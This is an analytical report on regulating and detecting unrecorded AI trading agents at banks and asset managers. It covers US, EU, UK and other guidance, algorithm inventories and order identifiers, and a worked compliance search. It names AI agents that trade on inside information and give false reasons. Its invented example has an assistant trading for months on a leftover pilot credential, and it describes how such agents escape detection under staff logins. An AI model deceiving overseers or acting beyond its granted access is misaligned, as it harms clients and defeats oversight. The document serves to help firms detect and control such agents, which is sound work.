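When an agent uses a statistical model, the guidance covers only part of the process. Suppose the agent reads the model's forecast and decides on that basis to lower the share target to 55%. The bank would test whether the forecast was accurate, because the guidance covers forecasts, but the guidance does not cover the agent's investment decision to set the target at 55%.

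The same footnote adds that a bank's risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any system the guidance doesn't cover. This leaves the bank responsible for its agents but doesn't require any specific control, such as an inventory of agents or a record of their decisions.

The exclusion of agents has limited effect because SR 26-2 requires little of the models it does cover. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that doesn't follow it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone. It describes a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas the 2011 version said banks should maintain one. It explains the benefits of documentation in two sentences and doesn't mention records of individual decisions. Even if the agencies had included agents in April, a bank would not have had to keep the agents' prompts or reasoning.

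### A gap or a delay

Some commentators saw the exclusion as a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that the new guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about agentic AI themselves. The old guidance never mentioned language models, but its broad definition of a model gave a bank's risk staff an argument for inspecting an agent. Under the new guidance, a trading desk can cite the footnote to oppose that inspection.

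Others read the exclusion of agents as a deliberate delay. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the agencies left agents out because the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework, not necessarily because agents needed no governance. FINOS, an industry group that develops open-source software for finance, took a similar view. Its *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) treats the exclusion as an opportunity to comment, since the agencies had promised to ask for information.

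The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised that request "in the near future". It would cover banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, a consulting firm's analysis, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), still described the request as planned. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists bulletins up to 2 December, does not include it. The agencies could have published it elsewhere, but there is no sign that they have.

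Legally, the exclusion is better read as a delay. A footnote in non-binding guidance cannot cancel a bank's duty to keep order tickets or look after trust accounts. The agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices, a broad legal category for conduct that endangers a bank. But nearly eight months after the exclusion, a risk manager who wants the trading desk to store an agent's reasoning still can't cite a federal banking standard that requires it.

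Supervisors may also now find it harder to object. The OCC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices in August 2026. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the threshold for supervisory criticism, because they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. A higher threshold would matter for portfolio agents because their unexplained trades can lose a client a lot of money without threatening the bank.

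### An examiners' framework that covers agents

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, questioning banks in October about whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. A few weeks earlier, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already had some of the tools they needed.

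On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that is mainly about generative and agentic systems. Following a recent executive order, it calls AI "super intelligence", a term that also covers ordinary AI systems. The framework includes banks' market activities, so an examiner could use it to assess a portfolio agent.

The OCC's approach to risk suits this problem better than the definition in SR 26-2. The OCC suggests classifying a system by its possible consequences, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, an agent that can sell 11 million euros of shares deserves close attention even if it runs on a small, old language model.

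Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before it deploys an agent: what the agent is for, who may use it, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person has to review them. A complete inventory with an accountable owner for each use may support this documentation. The framework also suggests that a bank consider how to manage the data that a system creates through prompts, outputs and logs. Among the US banking texts, this is the closest to covering an agent's prompts.

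An examiner may ask a bank for a list of its agents, but Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A bank without a list will probably face difficult questions, but it would not have broken a rule simply by departing from the framework. An examiner who relies on the bank's list will also miss any agent that isn't on it.

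State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, are also preparing to examine AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. These materials could be particularly useful at smaller banks, for which SR 26-2 has limited relevance. State attorneys general would go further, and *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their appeal to Congress with the federal agencies' decision to leave agents out of their guidance.

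The rules for purchased software could also change. The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September and extended the comment period in November. The guidance could affect agents that suppliers add to their products as new features.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU has a general logging duty for AI, but it does not cover portfolio agents. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them as part of the documentation they already maintain under financial services law.

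The Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. It does not list algorithmic trading. The list targets systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example by unfairly denying someone a loan. A bad trade mainly affects clients' money and markets, and the EU already regulates algorithmic trading under MiFID II, its main law on investment services.

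The EU AI Act originally applied its high-risk duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The timing doesn't affect a firm whose only AI system is a portfolio agent, because that use isn't listed.

Even if the EU added trading agents to its list of high-risk systems, Articles 12 and 19 would not guarantee a record of their decisions. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not specify exactly which events the log should contain. A log could show that the agent retrieved a news story at 10:02 and placed an order at 10:04 without including the story or the agent's reasons.

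Hidden trading can also last longer than the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The changes at Two Sigma went on for 21 months. A firm that discovered an agent's hidden trading after that long, and had kept only six months of logs, would have lost the first 15 months. The adviser's five-year rule would have preserved every order from that period, but not the explanations.

The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) warns that organizations may satisfy such duties with documents that can't explain a single case. It proposes a drill in which the organization picks one real outcome and tries to reconstruct it from records within a short time. For the 11 million euro sale, staff would have to find what the agent received, what it produced, who reviewed it and which version was running. No EU rule requires this drill for a portfolio agent, but a firm that ran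 one would learn what its legally required records leave out.

EU firms have other duties that apply indirectly to agents. Retail funds must be able to reconstruct their orders. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires financial firms to identify and document their information systems, and that documentation would be incomplete if it omitted an agent.

### International and voluntary guidance

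In a case study from the Financial Stability Board's consultation report on how financial institutions use AI, an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. An asset manager could do the same with the 66/34 portfolio by letting the agent propose a 55% target and having the investment committee decide, which would leave a separate record of the decision.

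The Board can't impose this on a firm. Its recommendations take effect only if national authorities adopt them, and its members aren't legally required to do so.

The clearest call for firms to record an agent's reasoning comes from the industry itself. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of a voluntary framework, calls for firms to capture all agent actions, reasoning processes and decision factors in enough detail for a forensic investigation. It justifies this partly by saying that regulators require detailed audit trails for automated decisions. For trading, that overstates what the US rules on orders and the AI Act require. A better reason to keep these records is that a firm without them may be unable to answer a client's questions.

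### Who answers when nobody approved the agent

Ruppert notes that an agent, in the ordinary sense, is someone authorized to act for another person or an organization. An unrecorded AI agent has no authorization, and because it is software, a client can't sue it and a regulator can't fine it. Responsibility falls on the firm and the people who work there.

Suppose the clients' agreement requires the firm to return the portfolio to 60% shares, and an analyst's unapproved agent sells 11 million euros of shares instead of the required 6 million. Shares then rise by 4% while bonds don't move. The clients end up with 200,000 euros less than they should have, which is 4% of the extra 5 million sold. Because the clients hired the firm, it can't pass the loss on to them by proving that its managers didn't know about the agent.

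The firm probably can't cancel the sale either. The order came through its own login, so the broker had good reason to think it was genuine, and brokers' contracts commonly make customers responsible for orders placed with their credentials. The firm would have to buy the shares back at the higher price.

The SEC can also act against an adviser without proving that anyone intended to harm clients. Section 206(2) of the Investment Advisers Act prohibits conduct that operates as a fraud on clients, even if the adviser was only negligent. A case would therefore depend largely on what a careful firm would have done. A firm that restricted its logins, checked where orders came from and caught the agent within a week would be in a much better position than one that let everyone on the desk share a password for two years.

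Individual managers are harder to hold responsible. The SEC can penalize a firm or a manager for failing to reasonably supervise a person who breaks the law, but an AI agent is not a person. If an analyst secretly connected the agent, the analyst's conduct could be the violation. If the agent came with a software update and nobody noticed it, there may be no violation by a person. Regulators would then have to rely on the firm's own duties, such as keeping accurate order records and having workable compliance policies.

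The law is least settled for offences that depend on what someone knew. In the experiments, agents traded on inside information and gave false reasons for the trades. Suppose an unrecorded agent finds a merger tip in a shared mailbox and buys the stock, but no employee has connected the tip with the trade. US insider trading law generally requires intent or something close to it, and courts don't appear to have decided whether a firm can have that intent when only its software had put the facts together. The firm could still be liable, because advisers have a separate duty to maintain policies against the misuse of inside information.

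Each of these disputes is harder for the firm without a record. The firm may be able to show that the agent never received the tip, or that the 55% target followed from a reasonable reading of the mandate, but only if it kept the agent's inputs and instructions. Otherwise its main evidence will be order tickets, which may name the wrong person.

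## Algorithm inventories and identifiers on orders

UK and EU rules on algorithmic trading predate AI agents, but they could help expose an unrecorded one. For many trades, a firm has to report whether a person or an algorithm made the investment decision, and it has to give each algorithm a code. If the firm also keeps an inventory of approved algorithms, it can compare the reported codes with the inventory to find any algorithm that trades without being listed. But the firm supplies the codes itself, so the comparison can miss an agent that uses a person's login.

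### What an inventory should contain

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, describes such an inventory in detail. In a supervisory statement known as SS5/18, the PRA (2018) expects a firm that trades by algorithm to keep one comprehensive inventory, with these details for each algorithm:

- a unique identifier and a brief overview
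- its status, such as in use, under development or recently retired
- the dates of its approval and retirement
- the regions, asset classes, instruments, desks and portfolios it is approved for
- any restrictions imposed at approval
- its owner or owners
- a link to its documentation

Staff who did not develop the algorithms should review the inventory at least once a year. The PRA also expects an inventory of risk controls that gives each control's current setting and the people who may change it.

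SS5/18 treats any variation of an algorithm as a new algorithm, which needs its own testing and approval. It also warns firms against splitting a significant change into smaller ones that get less rigorous tests. For an AI agent, a prompt with a new target range would probably count as a variation.

A wider group of investment firms has to follow *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. RTS 6 requires firms to review all their trading algorithms every year, which they can hardly do without a list, but it doesn't prescribe the list's fields. Firms must record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order they send to a trading venue.

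How well firms do this is only partly known. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. Most had complete inventories, and many recorded who owned each algorithm, who could operate it and in which markets. Some inventories didn't name the approved operators, and some firms had a poor technical understanding of algorithms they had bought. The FCA made two of the firms formally attest to their progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

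The review relied on self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. The FCA doesn't report comparing any inventory with a firm's orders, so its finding that most inventories were complete may only mean that the listed algorithms had all their details. The reviewed firms earn their income from algorithms, and an asset manager that uses only a few may keep a less careful list.

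### How an order identifies the decision-maker

An investment firm has to send its regulator a transaction report by the end of the working day after a trade. The UK form has 65 fields and is set out in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 ANNEX I* (2017), part of the standard known as RTS 22. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for execution. The firm identifies a person by a national identifier and an algorithm by a code of up to 50 characters that the firm assigns. The code must be unique, and the firm can't reuse it later for another algorithm.

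When an agent decides to sell 11 million euros of shares and a conventional algorithm splits the sale into small orders, the agent's code goes in field 57 and the conventional algorithm's code goes in field 59. If someone outside the firm, such as a client who gave detailed instructions, decided how to execute the trade, the firm enters "NORE" in field 59, according to reporting guidance reproduced by Better Regulation.

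Trading venues keep their own order records under another standard, RTS 24. These records include orders that never led to a trade. Field 4 identifies who made the investment decision, and field 5 identifies who was responsible for execution.

The UK field numbers will change on 3 April 2028. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the transaction report from 65 fields to 52, and the new rules, in the FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), move the investment decision to field 51. It stays in field 4 of the venues' order records. The EU form also uses fields 57 and 59, but these may change too, because ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published a report on simplifying transaction reporting in July 2026.

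Often a person and an algorithm both contribute to a decision, and the firm has to determine which had primary responsibility, using criteria it sets itself. Under the new UK guidance, the FCA expects a person named as responsible to have some practical involvement in the decisions, and suggests that senior managers may not be suitable. So a firm could not simply name the head of the desk on every trade an agent makes. It is less clear what the firm should do about a trader who routinely approves the agent's proposals without reading them.

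### Whether a portfolio agent counts as an algorithm

An agent needs a code only if it counts as an algorithm. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines an algorithm broadly, as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. Its examples of algorithmic trading include automated decisions to rebalance a portfolio. The briefing isn't binding, but national supervisors are likely to use it.

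ESMA treats trading as algorithmic when an algorithm determines an order's parameters, even if a trader has to release each order. Some firms argue that this release step means they don't trade by algorithm. On ESMA's reading, an agent that proposes selling 11 million euros of shares is engaged in algorithmic trading even if a trader clicks "approve".

The briefing makes an exception for software that only informs a trader of an investment opportunity, as long as the execution isn't algorithmic either. If a chatbot tells an analyst that shares look expensive and the analyst decides how much to sell, the exception probably applies. If the chatbot suggests selling 11 million and the analyst types that number into an order, the chatbot has in effect determined the quantity.

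ESMA warns that without a common definition of an algorithm, firms may report too few of theirs and fail to test or document the rest. It sees a greater risk when the algorithm is part of an outside supplier's system. A firm that uses such an algorithm stays fully responsible for it and should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. A firm that rents a language model can't switch off the model itself, but it can meet that condition by controlling the agent's access to the order system.

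The briefing also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they retrain it or replace a data feed. Small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, which is similar to what happened through the ticket system at Two Sigma.

### Three orders checked against an inventory

Suppose the firm that manages the 66/34 portfolio has three algorithms in its inventory.

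| Code | What it does | Owner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| REB-01 | Restores the 60% share target | Portfolio manager | In use |
| CASH-02 | Invests dividends in bonds | None; the owner left in March | In use |
| EXE-04 | Splits large orders | Head of trading | In use |

On the day of the check, the firm places three orders.

| Order | Trade | Investment decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
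| 1 | Sell 6 million euros of shares | REB-01 | EXE-04 |
| 2 | Buy 400,000 euros of bonds | CASH-02 | EXE-04 |
| 3 | Sell 5 million euros of shares | AG-07 | EXE-04 |

A compliance officer can check them in a few steps:

1. Collect every code from the investment decision and execution fields: REB-01, CASH-02, AG-07 and EXE-04.
2. Look up each code in the inventory and list those without an entry. The list contains AG-07, from order 3.
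3. Go through the inventory and list every entry without a current owner. The list contains CASH-02.
4. For the remaining codes, check that the order was within the algorithm's approved portfolio and restrictions. Order 1 passes, because the rule requires exactly that sale.

Orders 1 and 3 together sell 11 million euros of shares and leave the share weight at 55%. Each order looks ordinary by itself. The check finds the problem without anyone judging whether selling shares was a good idea.

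Neither finding proves misconduct. AG-07 may be an approved algorithm that someone forgot to list, and CASH-02 may work perfectly well. But nobody is responsible for CASH-02, so if it starts buying the wrong bonds, no one may notice or know how to stop it. The firm should find a new owner for CASH-02 or retire it, and block AG-07 until someone explains it.

The firm could also run this check before an order is sent by having its order management system reject unlisted codes. SS5/18 includes order attribution among the minimum risk controls. The comparison is harder for a regulator, because it receives the codes in transaction reports but normally doesn't hold the firm's inventory. The PRA can ask to see a firm's inventory, but it would first need a reason to do so.

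### An agent under a person's code

An unrecorded agent is unlikely to have a code like AG-07, because someone would have to create the code and enter it in the order system, which comes close to declaring the agent. If an analyst instead connects the agent through a trader's login, the system will probably fill in the trader's identifier automatically.

Order 3 then carries the code of an authorized employee. The firm repeats the check and finds only CASH-02. Adding a list of staff to the comparison doesn't help, because the trader is on that list.

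RTS 22 requires firms to reconcile their trading records regularly with samples of the data their regulator received. The reconciliation finds errors that arose between the order system and the report. If the login put the wrong identifier on the order, the reporting team can do everything correctly and still send the regulator a false report, because both records contain the same mistake and the reconciliation finds no difference.

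An agent could also trade under a listed algorithm's code by using that algorithm's service credential. If the algorithm follows a fixed rule, as REB-01 does, the firm can catch this by recalculating the trade, since the rule would never sell 11 million at 66/34. The firm can't recalculate a trader's judgement, so it needs other evidence of whether the trader made the decision, such as records of the device and program behind each login.

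The new UK rules leave a similar gap for firms that don't have to report their own trades. The venue must record the algorithm responsible for such a firm's order, or leave the field blank if there was none. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code for transaction reports that venues submit, NPEX, which means an unidentified person made the decision. If a firm doesn't tell the venue about an AI agent, the agent's trades will therefore look like those of an unidentified person.

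### Asset managers outside the rules

Many asset managers don't have to follow all of these rules. SS5/18 applies only to PRA-supervised firms, mostly banks, and the FCA alone supervises most asset managers. The UK's new definition of a firm that must report transactions excludes "a collective portfolio management investment firm", which means a fund manager that also has permission to provide certain investment services, such as managing portfolios for individual clients. Managers that only run funds generally aren't investment firms under these rules anyway.

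Two identical 66/34 portfolios can therefore leave different records. If an investment firm manages the portfolio for a pension scheme, its report should identify the person or algorithm that decided to sell. If a fund manager runs the same portfolio as a retail fund, a broker usually executes and reports the trade. The broker's report can identify the fund manager as a company, but it has no field for an agent inside that company.

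EU rules on algorithmic trading cover some otherwise exempt managers if they are members of an exchange or similar venue, but most trade through brokers instead. If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA considers the executing firm to be engaged in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. That gives the broker a reason to ask its clients about their algorithms, but it has to rely on their answers.

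The UK changes may also remove some information that regulators now receive. An investment firm can already pass its order and the required details to another firm, which reports the trade for both. Today those details include a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the first firm. The FCA's list for 2028 omits that code and includes only the client, anyone acting for the client under a power of representation, and the first firm's trading capacity and company identifier. A manager that uses this arrangement may have the only record of the code, so it has more reason to keep the code on its own orders.

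### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Even a complete inventory with correct codes can be wrong about which software is running. The SEC's 2013 order against Knight Capital describes an example from 1 August 2012, when the firm was one of the largest traders of US shares.

Knight had prepared new code for its order router, which ran on eight servers. The new code replaced Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed, and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight's procedures did not require a second technician to do so.

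When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the requested amount. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted those shares and had not retested Power Peg, so the server kept trading. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unwanted positions worth several billion dollars and lost more than $460 million.

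An inventory entry for the router would have listed the new code as in use and Power Peg as retired, because that is what Knight's staff believed. To find the mistake, someone had to compare that entry with the code on all eight servers, which a program can do by calculating a short fingerprint of each server's code. Seven fingerprints would have matched the approved version's, and Knight could have kept the eighth server switched off.

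Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. A reliable record of which code each server was running might have prevented that.

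Knight's error was in conventional software, and the firm noticed the trades almost immediately. An agent that sells 5 million euros too much in shares may go unnoticed for much longer. A firm can also run several copies of an agent, and if it updates the prompt for seven and misses the eighth, that copy will follow the old mandate under the same identifying code. The inventory therefore needs to include the approved version of the prompt and model, and the firm needs to compare every running copy with it automatically.

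### Inventories of models and AI

Supervisors want firms to list other systems besides trading algorithms. Broader guidance on models and AI may cover an agent even if the trading rules don't.

| Guidance | Firms covered | What belongs in the inventory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRA's SS1/23 | UK banks and similar firms with approval to use internal models for their capital requirements | Models, defined broadly | In effect since May 2024 |
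| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks, insurers and similar institutions | Models with more than negligible risk, expressly including AI | Final; effective 1 May 2027 |
| Singapore's AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions, including asset managers | AI systems, including agents | Proposed in November 2025, with a 12-month transition once final |

SS1/23 doesn't mention AI agents, but it defines a model as something that uses theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input into output, which can be qualitative. A language model that recommends a portfolio fits this definition quite well. The US guidance SR 26-2, by contrast, excludes agents. Under SS1/23, firms should also compare a model's intended use with its actual use. This could show that an agent approved for research has started to choose trades, but only if someone checks what the agent does instead of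 asking its owner.

Canada's guideline lets firms leave models with negligible risk out of their inventories. This is sensible for a program that formats reports, but a firm cannot know that an agent's risk is negligible until someone assesses it. An analyst who considers an agent a harmless research aid may never submit it for assessment. The guideline also does not cover most Canadian asset managers, which answer to provincial regulators.

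Singapore's proposal would be the most useful of the three for finding portfolio agents, because it covers asset managers and explicitly mentions agents. It would require firms to identify where they use AI before they rate the risk of each use. Firms would therefore do some of the work of finding these systems, although the proposal does not prescribe a search method.

### An entry for a portfolio agent

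The fields in SS5/18 are a good start for an agent's inventory entry, but they don't include the tools it can use or the credentials it holds. The table shows a fuller entry for an approved agent that rebalances the 66/34 portfolio, along with an independent record that could confirm each field.

| Field | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The portfolio manager, with a named deputy | Current staff list |
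| Purpose | Restore the 60% share target | The client's mandate |
| Accounts | This portfolio only | The broker's list of accounts traded |
| Tools | Prices, holdings and trade proposals; no news | Log of tool calls |
| Credentials | Its own; can propose trades but not approve them | Login system's permissions |
| Limits | At most 7 million euros of share sales a week | Limits set in the order system |
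| Model version | Name and version of the model, and a fingerprint of the prompt | The settings of every running copy |
| Approver | Risk committee, 1 October 2026 | Committee minutes |
| Review date | 1 April 2027, or earlier after a material change | Calendar kept by risk staff |
| Shutdown method | Revoke the credential, cancel open orders and call the deputy | Result of the latest test |

The entry also needs a unique code, which the firm puts on every order that results from the agent's decisions. Without the code, these details cannot be linked to a trade.

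The agent's 7 million euro limit allows the 6 million sale but blocks one of 11 million. It has to apply to the total sold, because the agent could otherwise sell 11 million in two orders of 5.5 million. ESMA likewise expects firms that split orders to check the sum as well as each small order. It also expects limits that traders can't override themselves. Otherwise, the portfolio manager could raise the agent's limit to 12 million from the trading screen while the inventory still showed 7 million.

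The model version may be the hardest field to keep accurate, because a supplier can change a hosted model without changing its name. The entry should therefore also give the date the firm last ran its test cases. The owner field can also mislead, because a firm could formally meet the requirement by listing the same executive as the owner of 200 agents, even if that person couldn't explain any of them.

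The PRA expects firms to decide in advance what happens to outstanding orders in a shutdown and who may restart trading, and to test how quickly the shutdown procedure works. The test matters more for an agent that shares a credential with other software, because revoking that credential could stop the whole desk, which is another reason to give each agent its own.

### Undeclared agents and the effect of bans

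People who hide an agent won't add it to the inventory. The annual review in SS5/18 won't find it if the reviewers only read the list and ask the owners whether it is correct.

But the list greatly narrows the search for such an agent. Suppose the firm places 2,000 orders in a month, and 1,850 carry the codes of listed algorithms whose own logs confirm that they generated them. An investigator can concentrate on the other 150, which carry a person's code. Without the list, all 2,000 would need an explanation. An employee who has seen the inventory form also can't easily claim not to have known that agents need approval.

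A firm might instead ban all agents it hasn't built itself. One objection is that strict bans encourage people to hide them. Suppose an agent saves an analyst five hours a week. Under a ban, the analyst can keep those hours only by hiding the agent. If the firm approves most agents within a few days, with restrictions that reduce the saving to four hours, hiding the agent saves only one more hour. The risk of dismissal may deter someone from hiding an agent for one hour a week but not for five. These numbers are invented, and there seems to be no good evidence on how employees of financial firms respond to such rules.

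The objection is stronger against a ban on using chatbots for research, which is hard to enforce because an employee can use a phone. A ban on unlisted agents placing orders is easier to enforce, because an agent needs a credential that the firm controls. It also protects clients from the most direct harm. A firm could therefore forbid any unlisted agent from reaching the order system and make other uses of AI easy to declare.

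A firm could start its inventory with a month in which employees can declare existing agents without being disciplined. Each agent would lose its access to orders until someone had reviewed it, and the firm would preserve the agent's settings and memory. The firm would have to tell employees that it could not rule out action by a regulator or compensation claims by clients, so some would keep quiet. Those who had only used an agent to draft orders would have little to fear, and their declarations would show the firm which desks to examine more closely.

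## A worked search for an unrecorded rebalancing agent

A firm's inventory won't list an unrecorded agent, so the firm has to look for it in records that exist whether or not anyone declared the agent. The asset manager in this example, its supplier and all the figures are invented. The firm has 60 employees and 40 client accounts. In the spring, it tested an assistant from its risk software supplier. The assistant read the firm's risk report and suggested trades to bring portfolios back to their target weights. The supplier received a service credential for the pilot. Nobody withdrew the credential when the pilot ended, and the assistant has been trading with it ever since.

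The firm's leadership doesn't know this. In October, a compliance officer sets out to establish who decided on each of the previous quarter's trades.

### Backward from the broker and the custodian

The officer has to start with each completed trade and trace it back to a decision. If the officer started with the firm's approved orders and checked that each led to the right trade, all of them would pass, and the assistant's trades would never come up, because nobody approved them.

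The list of trades should come directly from outside the firm. The order management system contains only the orders that passed through it, so it would miss trades that an agent placed on a broker's website. Brokers can supply every fill, but the firm may not know every broker it uses. The custodian's records cover shares and bonds traded through any broker, because the custodian settles those trades. For futures, the firm needs statements from the broker that clears them. It should also ask for cancelled and rejected orders, which don't change the holdings.

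The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, recommends similar cross-checking in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The paper advises organizations to check agents' reports against system logs through several independent monitoring systems.

The officer's search goes as follows:

1. Collect all fills for the quarter from the brokers and compare them with the custodian's settled trades. There are 9,600.
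2. Match each fill to an order, using the broker's order number or, if that is missing, the account, security, quantity and time. One order can have many fills.
3. Look for a named person who approved the order. This accounts for 9,120 fills and leaves 480.
4. Sort the 480 by the login that sent the order.

| Group | Fills | Share of all fills |
|---|---|---|
| Order with a named human approver | 9,120 | 95.0% |
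| Routine automatic transactions | 60 | 0.6% |
| Clerical errors | 24 | 0.3% |
| Orders sent with the pilot's service credential | 396 | 4.1% |

Sorting by login saves a lot of work, because a person would need 40 hours to examine all 480 fills at five minutes each. One credential accounts for 396 of them. The 60 automatic transactions come from two programs that reinvest dividends and convert currencies, and the officer can recalculate those transactions from the dividend payments and cash balances.

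The other 24 need to be checked individually, because it is easy to call anything unexplained a "clerical error". In each case, the approver had either entered the approval under the wrong order number or taken the order by phone and forgotten to record it, and an email or phone recording confirms this.

The search also shows that somebody had put the pilot's credential in a group exempt from human approval. The order system has this exemption for routine automatic transactions, so it let the assistant's trades through.

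Some of the 9,120 matched fills may not be human decisions, because an agent that used a trader's login could have a named approver on every order. The officer can check them for approvals given within a second or two, or while the approver was on holiday, but an agent that trades at a normal pace during working hours may pass both tests.

### The 90-second pattern

Of the 396 fills, 348 came within 90 seconds of a refresh of the risk report. The report refreshes every half hour, so the 90-second windows cover 5% of the trading day. If the trades had nothing to do with the report, about 20 fills would be in those windows.

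Fills from the same order tend to arrive together, so the 348 are not independent. But they followed 116 different refreshes, which is far too many for coincidence. The other 48 fills may have taken longer to execute, since an order can wait hours for a buyer. The officer should check when the orders were sent.

The pattern shows that something reacts to the report faster than a person normally would. It doesn't show that a language model is involved, because a simple script could produce the same timing. Someone who stole the credential could also automate trades. The officer needs other evidence to establish what is using the credential, where it runs and who set it up.

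### Credentials and delegated permissions

A list of credentials shows which software can reach the order system and sometimes who requested access. Suppose the firm has 140 service credentials and 12 of them can send orders. If 11 of those 12 have a current owner and purpose, the officer has to investigate only one.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security controls, warns that teams often share service accounts and sometimes discover them only during an audit. It recommends keeping an inventory of each account's owner, purpose and review date, and checking at least every quarter that every active account is authorized. Like the search through the fills, its method works backward, listing the accounts that exist in the login systems and comparing them with the inventory.

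CIS also recommends disabling accounts after 45 days without activity, but this would not have caught the pilot's credential, because the assistant used it almost every day. An expiry rule would have worked better, such as those in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) from NIST, the US standards agency. The text reproduced by Open Security Architecture includes automatically removing or disabling temporary accounts after a set period, and disabling accounts that have expired or no longer belong to anyone. If the firm had set the credential to expire after six weeks, the assistant would have lost its access when the pilot ended.

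Delegated permissions need a separate search. An employee can let an outside program act for them by clicking "allow", which gives the program a digital token instead of a password. The token may keep working after the employee changes the password or forgets about the program. The officer should list these permissions for every person who can trade, with the date and scope of each.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly comparing a registry of agents with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unregistered agent or key. It also recommends that agents' delegations have an expiry date and a recorded chain showing who granted what to whom. But it warns that actions under a trusted agent's identity produce logs that look legitimate, which delays detection. It says organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out trading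 clients' money.

Agents can pass a permissions review while their transactions go wrong. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), a paper from the consultancy PwC, describes an illustrative company whose agents pass every access review for nine months. No agent has conflicting permissions, but together they pay commissions that exceed the profit on 87 deals, and only a manual check of profit margins reveals the problem. PwC sells advice on such problems, but the reasoning holds for the asset manager, because the pilot's credential is allowed to send orders and a permissions review would therefore not flag it.

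Most false alarms come from old but harmless software, such as a program that downloads prices and has no listed owner. The credential search misses any agent that uses a person's own login. Standards may eventually help with that. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, proposes a project on distinguishing agents from people in access systems and linking an agent's actions to the person who authorized them. In the draft, NIST still asks how to do much of this. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the outline of a November talk on NIST's next steps.

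### Network traffic and bills from model providers

If an agent inside the firm uses a hosted language model, the firm's network records should show connections to the model's provider. Encryption usually hides the text but not the time or the destination. A connection a few seconds before each suspicious order would be a strong lead, and it could identify the computer where the agent runs.

In this case the method finds nothing. The assistant runs on the supplier's servers, which contact the model provider themselves. The firm's network shows only traffic to the supplier, which the firm expects because it uses the supplier's risk report all day. The method would also miss an agent on an employee's home computer or one that runs a downloaded model.

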